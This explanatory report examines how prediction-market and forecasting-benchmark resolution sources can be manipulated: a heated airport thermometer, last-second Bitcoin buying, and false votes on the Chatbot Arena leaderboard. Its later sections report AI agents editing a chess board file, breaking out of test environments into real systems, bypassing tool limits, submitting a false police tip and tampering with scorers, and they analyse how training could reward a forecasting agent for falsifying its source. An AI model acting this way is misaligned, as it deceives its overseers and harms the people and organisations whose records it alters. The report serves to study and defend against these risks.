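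Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to a sensor at Le Bourget airport on April 19. According to Mealha, it did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund traders who lost money on them. It also did not answer reporters' questions. The new sensor may be harder to reach, but the contracts still depend on one thermometer.

If someone did heat the sensor, the station never recorded the true temperature. That makes the error harder to undo than a false edit on Wikipedia, where the page history preserves the earlier figure. Every website that copies the official reading also repeats the error. A resolver could still have found the problem by checking another station, if the contract's rules had allowed that.

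### Four degrees for twelve minutes

The Paris contracts were especially vulnerable because they used the daily maximum, which a single high reading can set. If a sensor reads 4°C too high for 12 minutes at the warmest time of day, the recorded maximum rises by 4°C. The same error later in the day has a smaller effect. On April 15, a 5°C jump in the reading raised the day's high by only 3.1°C because it came in the evening, after the air had cooled.

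A day has 1,440 minutes, so the same error changes a 24-hour average by only

4 × 12 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.03°C.

ForecastBench's French temperature questions use daily averages, so a brief spike would change the answer only if the two days being compared were almost equally warm. Someone would have to keep the sensor 4°C too warm for six hours to raise the average by a full degree, giving staff and weather enthusiasts much longer to notice.

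The protection depends on how the weather service calculates the average. If it uses 24 hourly readings and a spike raises one of them by 4°C, the average rises by 0.17°C. In some weather records, the daily average is the midpoint between the high and the low, so a spike that raises the high by 4°C raises the average by 2°C. A question writer who wants protection from short spikes therefore has to check the formula for the average.

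### The last ten seconds of a Bitcoin contract

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether Bitcoin's price will be at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new contract begins every five minutes, day and night. If Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left, someone who owns "up" shares can buy enough Bitcoin to lift the price back to where it started, collect $1 a share and then sell the Bitcoin. This trade changes the event itself because it actually raises the price. An AI agent with accounts on Polymarket and a Bitcoin exchange could do the same.

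In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for signs of this by combining more than 60 million Polymarket trades with records from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The contracts settle on a price that the data service Chainlink calculates from many exchanges, but Binance's price is usually within a few hundredths of a percent of it. The researchers, from Stanford and Singapore Management University, posted their first version on June 30 and have since added data up to the end of October.

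They divided each five-minute window into 30 ten-second slices, measured the gap between buying and selling on Binance in each, and compared the last slice with the first 25. In the eight weeks after the launch, the gap in the last slice was 50% larger, relative to the earlier slices, than it had been before Polymarket offered any contracts of this kind. Price movements in the last slice were 15% larger.

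About a tenth of the price movement in the last slice reversed within the next ten seconds. This did not happen before the contracts existed. If traders had been reacting to real news, the price should mostly have stayed at its new level.

The pattern was strongest when a push was most likely to change the outcome. In about 6% of windows, market prices still implied a 40 to 60% chance for each side ten seconds before the end. The final burst of buying or selling was about 3.9 times as large in those windows as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

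### How often the underdog won

Dai and colleagues then selected the 1,613 windows with the largest final bursts, a tenth of the total. In each, the gap between buying and selling in the last slice was at least 16 times its typical size earlier in the same window. These windows fell disproportionately at night and on weekends, when it takes less money to move the price. Their typical gap was $18,000 per slice, so a burst 16 times as large would be about $290,000.

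Some bursts pushed the price against the side that the market expected to win:

| Market's confidence in the favourite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog's win rate in normal windows | Underdog's win rate when a burst backed it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

A burst backed the underdog in 804 windows, and the underdog won about 411 of them. At normal rates it would have won about 129. The bursts therefore seem to have changed around 280 results, or nearly 2% of all the contracts traded in those eight weeks.

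The last row of the table also shows why someone could be willing to move a large market to win a bet in a much smaller one. Suppose someone buys 10,000 underdog shares at 10 cents each, for $1,000, and then spends $290,000 on Bitcoin in the final seconds. If they lose 0.1% when they sell the Bitcoin, moving the price costs them $290. With a 34% chance of success, the shares pay $3,400 on average, which leaves an expected profit of about $2,100.

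Any burst large enough to move the price can change the result, whatever the trader's reason. The table therefore shows that bursts decided contracts, but it doesn't show that the traders intended this. The main innocent explanation is hedging. A professional trader who has sold many "up" shares might buy Bitcoin to offset the losses they would take if the price rose.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the bursts of buying were hedges. When one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the value of the shares, so there is little to hedge, yet bursts overturned a third of those contracts. A hedger would also normally buy Bitcoin gradually as their exposure grew, while this buying came at the very end. The first reason is more persuasive, but it doesn't apply to contracts that were still close to even, so some bursts in those may have been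 hedges.

The estimate of who profited is less certain. The study identifies 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators and finds that they made $8.2 million in the 1,613 windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. But it counted an account as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of those windows and made at least $2,000 in them, so some may have been lucky. Binance's trade records do not identify the traders, so the researchers could not match an account to a burst. The $8.2 million also leaves out fees and anything the manipulators lost on their Bitcoin trades.

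### Longer contracts and averaged prices

One remedy that Dai and colleagues propose is to make the contracts longer, so that the price has more time to move away from its starting point. Their mathematical model treats each trade before the final push as either a buy or a sell. With an even number of trades, a push can change the result only if buys and sells are exactly equal. Let π be the chance that a trade comes from someone who knows the asset's true value, with all other trades random. After n trades, the chance of an exact balance is

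C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²) ÷ 4)^(n/2),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of buys and sells. If π is 0.3, this chance is about 46% after two trades, 15% after ten and 7% after 20.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts, which began in October 2025, fit this prediction. The extra buying or selling in their last ten seconds was about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contracts, and the price did not detectably reverse afterwards. ForecastBench's share-price questions have horizons of at least a week, so a last-minute push would be even less likely to change their answers.

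The other remedy is to average the settlement price over time. Polymarket announced this change on July 30, two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study. Since August 14, both the starting and final prices of the five-minute contracts have been 60-second averages. A price change that lasts only for the final ten seconds now moves the final price a sixth as much as before. A trader who could once win by raising Bitcoin's price 0.03% at the last moment would now have to raise it 0.18% for ten seconds, or keep it 0.03% higher for a full minute while other traders sold to them.

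The change appears to have worked. In the 79 days before it, bursts against a favourite with at least a 90% chance succeeded 27% of the time, while underdogs facing such favourites won 0.7% of normal windows. In the 79 days from August 14, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%. The researchers also found little evidence that manipulators had started to spread their trades over the full minute.

The reported fall in profits is even larger. Before the change, a group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the windows with the largest bursts. Afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000 in such windows. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because accounts picked for their past profits will include some that were lucky. The win rates are better evidence because they don't depend on choosing accounts.

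Chainlink's method already protected the contracts against a false price from one exchange, because it takes the median of several independent calculations, each covering many exchanges. But when someone pushes up the real price on Binance, other traders quickly buy wherever Bitcoin is cheaper, which raises the price on other exchanges too. Comparing several sources works well against a heated thermometer, since warming one sensor doesn't affect the next station, but it works much less well when someone changes the event itself.

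### The US rule on settlement data

US law allows exchanges to list contracts of this kind only if the contracts are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, enforces the requirement. Prediction markets that accept US customers are covered because they must register with the CFTC as "designated contract markets", as JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* explains.

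Kalshi is one of these registered markets. According to White's *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there*, Polymarket paid a $1.4 million fine in 2022 for offering unregistered contracts to Americans and later bought a regulated exchange so that it could return. But NPR reports that the Paris weather bet was placed on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange, and the Bitcoin trades that Dai and colleagues studied appear to have been made there too. The rule would therefore not have required anyone to vet the sensor or the settlement price in advance.

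In March 2026, CFTC staff published guidance on how registered markets should meet their obligations. When a filing covers several versions of a contract, staff expect the exchange to name its specific data sources and assess their "reliability, objectivity, and manipulation resistance", as quoted by InGame. An exchange that included the Paris contract in such a filing would have to explain why a single airport thermometer was hard to tamper with. The guidance also encourages exchanges to consider official data sources for sports contracts. Official data can prevent disputes over which score is right, but it can still be open to tampering, and the Paris reading was itself official data from Météo-France.

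The guidance creates no new obligations, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets*. Exchanges can list a contract by certifying for themselves that it complies, so the company that hopes to profit from the contract usually makes the first judgment about whether someone could manipulate it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that exchanges also have a continuing duty to prevent manipulation and disruptions to settlement once trading begins.

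On June 12, the CFTC proposed a broader rule that would replace bans on five categories of event contract with case-by-case reviews of whether a contract is in the public interest. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026) says the proposal favours sports contracts on aggregate results, such as a final score or a season's total, over those that depend on one person's actions. The reasoning resembles the case for averaging, since a player can miss one shot on purpose more easily than fix a whole season. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) says the proposal keeps the existing manipulation requirement. Public comments closed on July 27, and the rule was still a proposal in August.

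Dai and colleagues point out that CME Group, a large US futures exchange, already settles its hourly event contracts on an average price from the final 30 or 60 seconds. The CFTC's requirement does not cover AI benchmarks, so their organisers must decide for themselves whether a source is safe enough to use.

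## The Chatbot Arena leaderboard as a source for bets on AI models

Polymarket takes bets on which company has the best AI model and settles them using Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote from home. Bettors can vote too, and the companies in the ranking choose which models to enter. By contrast, anyone who wanted to change the Charles de Gaulle airport temperature reading used for other Polymarket bets had to tamper with a sensor or its data.

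The site started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and now call it Arena. It has become a business, which raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### How votes become a ranking

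A visitor types a request, and the site shows replies from two models without naming them. The visitor picks the better reply, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, explain that the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors from their results against one another. On the site's chess-style scale, if two models have scores A and B, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

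1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400)).

A program looks for the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. As in chess ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. If model X is 100 points ahead of model Y, and Y is 100 points ahead of model Z, the formula predicts that voters would prefer X to Z about 76% of the time, even if few voters have compared the two.

The leading models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard have close scores. In the week of November 16–22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Two more Google models followed with 1,520 and 1,513, and Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1,511. Carbon's seven-point lead means voters would prefer it to the second model about 51% of the time. Only two points separated the models in seventh and tenth place.

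The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports an extreme case in which researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first by removing just two of 57,477 votes. The gap between first and second place can therefore be very small. The researchers searched for the votes that mattered most, so any two false votes would not necessarily be enough to change the leader.

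### What Polymarket checks at noon

The main contract for June 2026 was Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* The winner was the company whose model ranked highest on the text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on June 30. If models shared a rank, Polymarket would compare their scores, including any decimals in the underlying data. If the scores were also equal, the company whose name came first alphabetically would win, so Google would beat xAI.

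These tie-breaks can matter because Arena treats score differences within the margin of error as ties. A statistically insignificant fraction of a point could therefore decide the contract. In an earlier Polymarket contract from 2025, *Will Google have the top AI model on February 28*, the score alone decided the winner unless there was an exact tie.

If the site was down at noon, Polymarket would use the first check after it came back. Someone who knocked the site offline could delay the answer but could not choose it directly. If the site closed permanently, Polymarket would use another source, which the rules don't name. But Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves to "no" if the site closes permanently.

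The leaderboard also has a style control setting, which adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting. The main June contract used the unadjusted ranking, while Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June style control on* used the adjusted one, so the same votes could produce different winners on the same day.

Polymarket has also offered contracts on individual models, such as Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20?*, and on longer periods, such as Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*. Trading has varied widely:

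| Contract | Amount traded |
|---|---|
| Best company on June 30, 2026, without style control | $5 million |
| Best company on June 30, 2026, with style control | $1 million |
| Any model reaching a given score by the end of 2026 | $89,000 |
| Best company on December 31, 2026 | $10,000 |
| Best model on June 20, 2026 | $8,000 |

The $5 million figure dates from May and the December contract's $10,000 from June, so both totals have probably grown since.

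### Bettors who vote and companies that choose the date

Like the Paris and Bitcoin contracts, these contracts depend on a reading taken at a single moment, in this case what the leaderboard shows at noon. If false votes put a model in first place and Arena doesn't remove them by noon, the model's owner is the correct answer under Polymarket's rules. Arena could delete the votes the next day, but the rules don't provide for a second check.

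A bettor could vote on Chatbot Arena by hand or try to use software. An AI agent with a browser could also vote, and it might be forecasting the result too. ForecastBench and Foresight Arena both take questions from Polymarket, so a contract on the best AI model could end up in a test of AI forecasters. If a developer's forecaster had predicted that the developer's own model would come first, that result would improve both the model's ranking and the forecaster's score.

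AI developers can also change the answer without casting any votes, by releasing a strong model shortly before the deadline or holding it back until the following month. 吳 (2026) reports in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that Polymarket's odds for October 2026 gave Google a 70% chance and Anthropic 23%. Meta's chance rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched Muse Wonder. An employee who knew the launch date could have bought shares at the lower price and more than doubled their money, although Polymarket forbids trading on nonpublic information.

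### A thousand false votes in a simulation

Huang and colleagues studied whether someone could change the ranking with false votes. Several of the site's founders were co-authors, and the team reported the weakness to the site in August 2024, months before publishing. They ran the experiment on an offline copy of the ranking system with 1.7 million past votes, so it did not affect the public leaderboard.

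False votes are useful only if the voter knows which model wrote each reply. In tests with 22 models, the researchers identified the target model with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. They then added false votes to the simulation and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 comparisons.

Huang and colleagues give these figures for moving a model into first place. The models are from 2024, and newer ones have long since replaced them at the top:

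| Starting place | Real votes for or against the model | False votes needed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 4th | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| 5th | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The figures in the last column are much larger because the site chooses which models to show, so the simulated attacker had to make about 65 comparisons for every useful vote. One person making 45,000 comparisons looks very unusual, which gives the site a better chance of noticing the attack. Models near the bottom of the ranking had fewer votes and were easier to move, and one climbed four places with 381 false votes.

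*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports a second simulation, also with about 1.7 million past votes, in which hundreds of false votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Neither simulation shows how many false votes someone would need today, because the models, the number of real votes and the site's defences have changed.

### The defences and their side effects

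In 2024, Chatbot Arena already used a bot-blocking service, limited how often people could use the site, looked for suspicious voters and discarded votes when a reply revealed the model's name. Huang and colleagues report that the site was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software.

These measures mostly work by making false votes more expensive. The researchers estimated that attacking a site with no defences would cost about $440. They also proposed rejecting or discounting repeated requests, which would cost an attacker about $2.20 for each new request. At that price, the 45,000 comparisons needed to move the second-placed model into first would cost about $99,000. That would make many small bets unprofitable, but perhaps not a large bet on a contract with millions of dollars in trading.

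Another proposal was to compare each person's votes with those of ordinary users. An attacker could avoid suspicion by following the published ranking whenever the target model wasn't involved. To catch this, the site could show people slightly altered scores and look for anyone whose votes matched the alterations. Larger alterations worked better in the researchers' tests, but they also changed the order of the models. This would be a bad defence for a leaderboard used to settle bets, because two people checking it at the same time might see different winners.

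The researchers acknowledge that no defence would reliably stop someone rich enough to hire many real people to vote. By November 2026, Arena offered free accounts but did not state on its homepage whether people needed one to vote. No public test of the current defences appears to exist.

### Has anyone done it?

When Huang and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The closest thing to a known case is an anonymous Reddit user's claim to have manipulated the votes and won at least $10,000 by betting on the ranking. The site's operators replied that their protections would have stopped a simple script and that they could filter out false votes without the voter noticing. Neither side seems to have published the records needed to check the user's claim.

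An AI developer could cast false votes more easily than an ordinary bettor because it can recognise its own model's replies more reliably. Goedecke, a software engineer who has worked on preventing online abuse, argues that Arena would have little reason to accuse a developer publicly, since it relies on developers for early access to models. Arena has also sold evaluations to developers since September 2025. These ties create a conflict of interest, but Arena's business also depends on people trusting its rankings. Goedecke offers no evidence that any developer has cast false votes.

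### Testing many versions and entering the best

Developers can also improve their models' rankings in ways the site allows. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, criticised the site for letting companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

This can raise a company's score even if all the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes, the measured win rate of an average model has a typical random error of about

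0.5 ÷ √3,000 ≈ 0.9 percentage points,

which is worth about six points on the leaderboard. The luckiest of 50 equally good versions would, on average, score about 2.25 times that error above its true level, or 14 points too high. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They said it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive and rejected the critics' claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, which they said came from a simulation with arbitrary numbers.

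The operators' estimate is more convincing, but even 11 points can matter to a bet, since only seven points separated the top two models in November 2026. It would matter less to a bet on which company would lead that week, because Google owned both models and Meta was 16 points behind. The advantage is greatest soon after a release, before many new votes have come in.

Singh and colleagues also submitted identical models to the live site and got different scores. LMArena replied that the scores, 1,069 and 1,054 in one example, were well within each other's margins of error. That is a good answer to the charge that the site measured the models incorrectly, but it doesn't address the concern about private testing, because a company that can choose between two scores that differ by chance will choose the higher one.

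Testing many versions can also help a company find one that voters prefer. LMArena considers this a useful service, but voters may prefer a reply for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Staff at Surge AI, which sells data to AI developers and so has its own interest in the debate, reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI also says Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick specifically for the leaderboard. A model tuned this way can win honest votes, and a Polymarket contract can correctly resolve in its favor, even if it isn't the best model for most uses.

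The critics also objected to how the site shared its data and removed models. They estimated that developers of proprietary models, whose weights are not public, received 61.4% of the data. According to The Decoder, they also found that the site had deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation and that it showed Google's and OpenAI's models most often. More comparisons give a developer more information about what voters like. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

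LMArena also said that private testing had been part of its public policy since March 2024 and was open to every developer. In the first months of 2025, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the AI company whose researchers led the study. This weakens the claim that only a few favoured companies could use private tests, though large companies have more versions to submit.

The site agreed to some changes. It planned to mark retired models and to label a new model's score "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The label would stay until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) called for the site to also publish how many versions each developer had tested. Polymarket's rules for June 2026 don't mention provisional scores, so a model could apparently win a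 contract while its score was still provisional.

One Kalshi contract lets people bet on which company will lead the coding table on LiveBench, a set of test questions, at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on December 31, 2026. Bettors can't sway the scores with false votes, because LiveBench doesn't use public voting. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) explains that LiveBench also rewrites its questions regularly so that models can't just memorise the answers. Developers can still train their models for the test and choose when to release them. Kalshi will ignore any revision made after the deadline, even one that corrects a scoring error.

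## AI agents that acted on real websites during tests

There seems to be no widely known case of an AI model editing the page that settles its own forecast, though one may have gone unnoticed. The closest evidence comes from agents that cheated on other kinds of tests and agents that acted on real websites when their developers had not intended them to.

### An edited chess board and a search for test answers

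*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told AI models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

The file served as a resolution source, since it showed who was winning. But the models had no honest way to succeed, whereas a forecaster can score quite well honestly. The file was also part of the game the models had been given, while a Wikipedia table belongs to other people. Both models are now old.

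In July 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A forecasting question about next month has no answer to find yet, so an agent determined to score well would have to change the answer instead. An agent willing to read a hidden file might not be willing to plant a false figure.

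People who use AI agents at work report smaller versions of the same behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 87 of them as metric spoofing and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so these counts are weak evidence of how often the behaviour happens.

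### Forms that Claude should not have submitted

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

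Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Two of the behaviours bear directly on forecasting. An agent that submits forms it shouldn't could also make improper wiki edits, since saving an edit is much like submitting a form. A developer who relies on a limited browsing tool to keep a forecasting agent from doing harm also needs to check that the limits hold.

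Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police later found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

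The model had no forecast to protect and apparently nothing to gain from a false tip. An agent can therefore put false information into a public body's records just because it treats a live page as a practice page. In Philadelphia, a spam filter screened tips from the form before they reached detectives, but most edits to an unprotected Wikipedia page appear immediately.

Anthropic responded by changing its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This prevents an agent in those evaluations from editing anything on the web, but also from looking up today's news, which a forecaster needs. A developer can give the agent a set of articles instead. The restriction does not cover bots that other people build on Claude and enter in public contests.

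### An 81-day delay and a one-week question

Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude submitted it, including the time taken to find the tip and to report it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police were angry about the delay.

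If an agent had instead put a false figure on July 18 in a table that settled a question on July 25, the same delay would have left the false answer in place for 74 days before the table's editors heard about it. FutureX would have released about ten more weekly sets of questions in that time. ForecastBench makes a new system wait 50 days to reach its main leaderboard, so the agent could have been on that leaderboard for a month by then.

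Anthropic did not discover until August 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in July, but the scan missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

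A search like this looks for break-ins and unexpected internet access. It might miss a forecasting agent's edit to a wiki, because the agent is supposed to have internet access and the edit isn't a break-in. Searching for edits to any page that settles an open question would be more useful. It would also take much less work, because the organisers already have a list of those pages.

### Real systems that models treated as simulated

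The January case was one of four that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of data in a practice network and told it it had no internet access. An outside partner had set up the tests wrongly, so the models could reach the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the agents' actions on real websites to the faulty set-up, which gave the model false information that "the model believed". Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation, but later concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their environment was real, and had recklessly continued with the task.

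The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and made it clearer each time that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the signs of a real environment were unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of this evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system.

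A forecasting agent would not normally be told that the internet is fake, so this mistake should be less likely. But a forecasting benchmark is a test, and an agent that recognises this might wrongly assume that the pages it visits are test copies.

Claude Opus 4.7 made an error that could carry over more easily to forecasting. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. A forecasting agent could similarly assume that it is meant to edit a page because the page has an edit button. The model went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. A plain rule against altering resolution sources might therefore help, and Metaculus' general competition rules don't contain one.

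In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models cheated at a rate of 33.0% on cybersecurity tasks under ordinary instructions and 8.5% under the strictest warnings, so a rule would not be enough by itself to prevent cheating.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on during tests of AI agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 35%). Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents using OpenAI models also took unauthorised actions online in a UK evaluation.

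The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six runs among 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 23,500. This rate isn't comparable with the 21% figure, because it counts break-ins among runs where internet access was possible, while the 21% counts a wider range of actions in runs that certainly had access. In both cases the models were instructed to attack something and ran without Anthropic's normal safeguards, so neither figure is a good guide to how an agent would behave when asked for the probability of a rate cut.

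### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Ordinary tasks are a closer comparison. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on them and publishes the results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched on December 1, 2026. Each rate is the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
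|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Only the tampering resembles editing a resolution source. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which has little to do with falsifying a record.

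The averages also don't show which scenarios the cheating happened in. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, as would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model might never alter a Wikipedia table, or might always do so if that task resembled the one scenario where it cheated. A shortcut in a storage task also benefits the model immediately, whereas a forecaster has to wait at least a week to benefit from a false answer.

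Even for one type of task, the measured rate of cheating varies widely between audits. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis' own audit found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. Gray Swan's numbers are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting what any of them would do in a forecasting contest.

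The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the argument for taking low-stakes cheating seriously. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers some experimental support, from 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

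Vaid's starting condition also resembles a badly worded forecasting question. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Forecasters are told much the same thing when a question resolves to whatever Wikipedia's table shows. But Vaid's agents could cheat within their own work, while a forecaster would have to alter a page that other people rely on.

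### What an agent would need to tamper with a source

An agent that set out to improve its score by changing a record would need four things.

An AI agent would need write access to alter a resolution source. An agent with a full browser can probably edit an unprotected wiki page, but not FRED's economic statistics or Yahoo's share prices unless it breaks into their systems.

It would need to know which source decides the answer and when, and ForecastBench's question file gives both.

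A forecasting agent would need enough time to falsify a source. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about ten to 34 hours of work, but a forecasting agent may stop within minutes, days before its question resolves. A false figure would then have to stay uncorrected until the question resolved, or the agent would have to arrange to come back. On ForecastBench's questions about change, however, such as the one on the chess rating, an agent could falsify the starting figure while still working on its forecast.

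Finally, an agent would need a reason to interfere with a resolution source. The most obvious is a reward that depends on the declared answer, but others are conceivable. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe case studies in which models pursued their own motives, such as shaping an evaluation or protecting another model, against a user's instructions. An agent forecasting which AI company will lead a leaderboard might have a similar motive, though there is no evidence that any agent has acted on one.

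Removing any one of the first three would usually be enough. Write access is the easiest to remove, since a forecaster doesn't need to save changes to other people's websites. Hiding the source would make forecasts worse, and keeping the agent's run short would not protect the starting figure.

### Training on settled questions and on live ones

How developers train an agent partly determines whether it has an incentive to tamper. Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and colleagues, in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained language models on OpenForesight, a large set of questions generated from past news stories. Their system retrieved articles from a stored collection instead of searching the live web. The model could not change the answers because they were already in the data.

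In training on live questions, by contrast, the model would make a forecast, perhaps take some actions, and get its reward when the question resolved. A common training method has a model attempt the same question several times, then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average.

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, and the true answer is no. In seven attempts it forecasts a 0.2 probability of yes and leaves the resolution source alone. In the eighth it forecasts 0.9 and changes the source so that the resolver declares yes.

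| | Brier score of the eighth attempt | Average of all eight | Eighth attempt compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled question, where the edit has no effect | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.67 worse |
| Live question, where the edit succeeds | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.55 better |

Training would discourage the whole attempt, including the edit, on the settled question, but on the live question it would encourage the model both to make the edit and to forecast confidently. If all eight attempts had forecast 0.9, they would all have benefited equally from the false answer, and training would not have favoured the one with the edit. So the method rewards tampering most when the model also changes its forecast to match.

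A model might learn to alter a source without planning to at first. While trying many actions on live pages, it might change a source by accident, score well and become slightly more likely to do it again. However, training on live questions is slow, because even the shortest ForecastBench question takes a week to produce a reward, and past news supplies far more questions. Developers can still train on live results while blocking the model from writing to websites.

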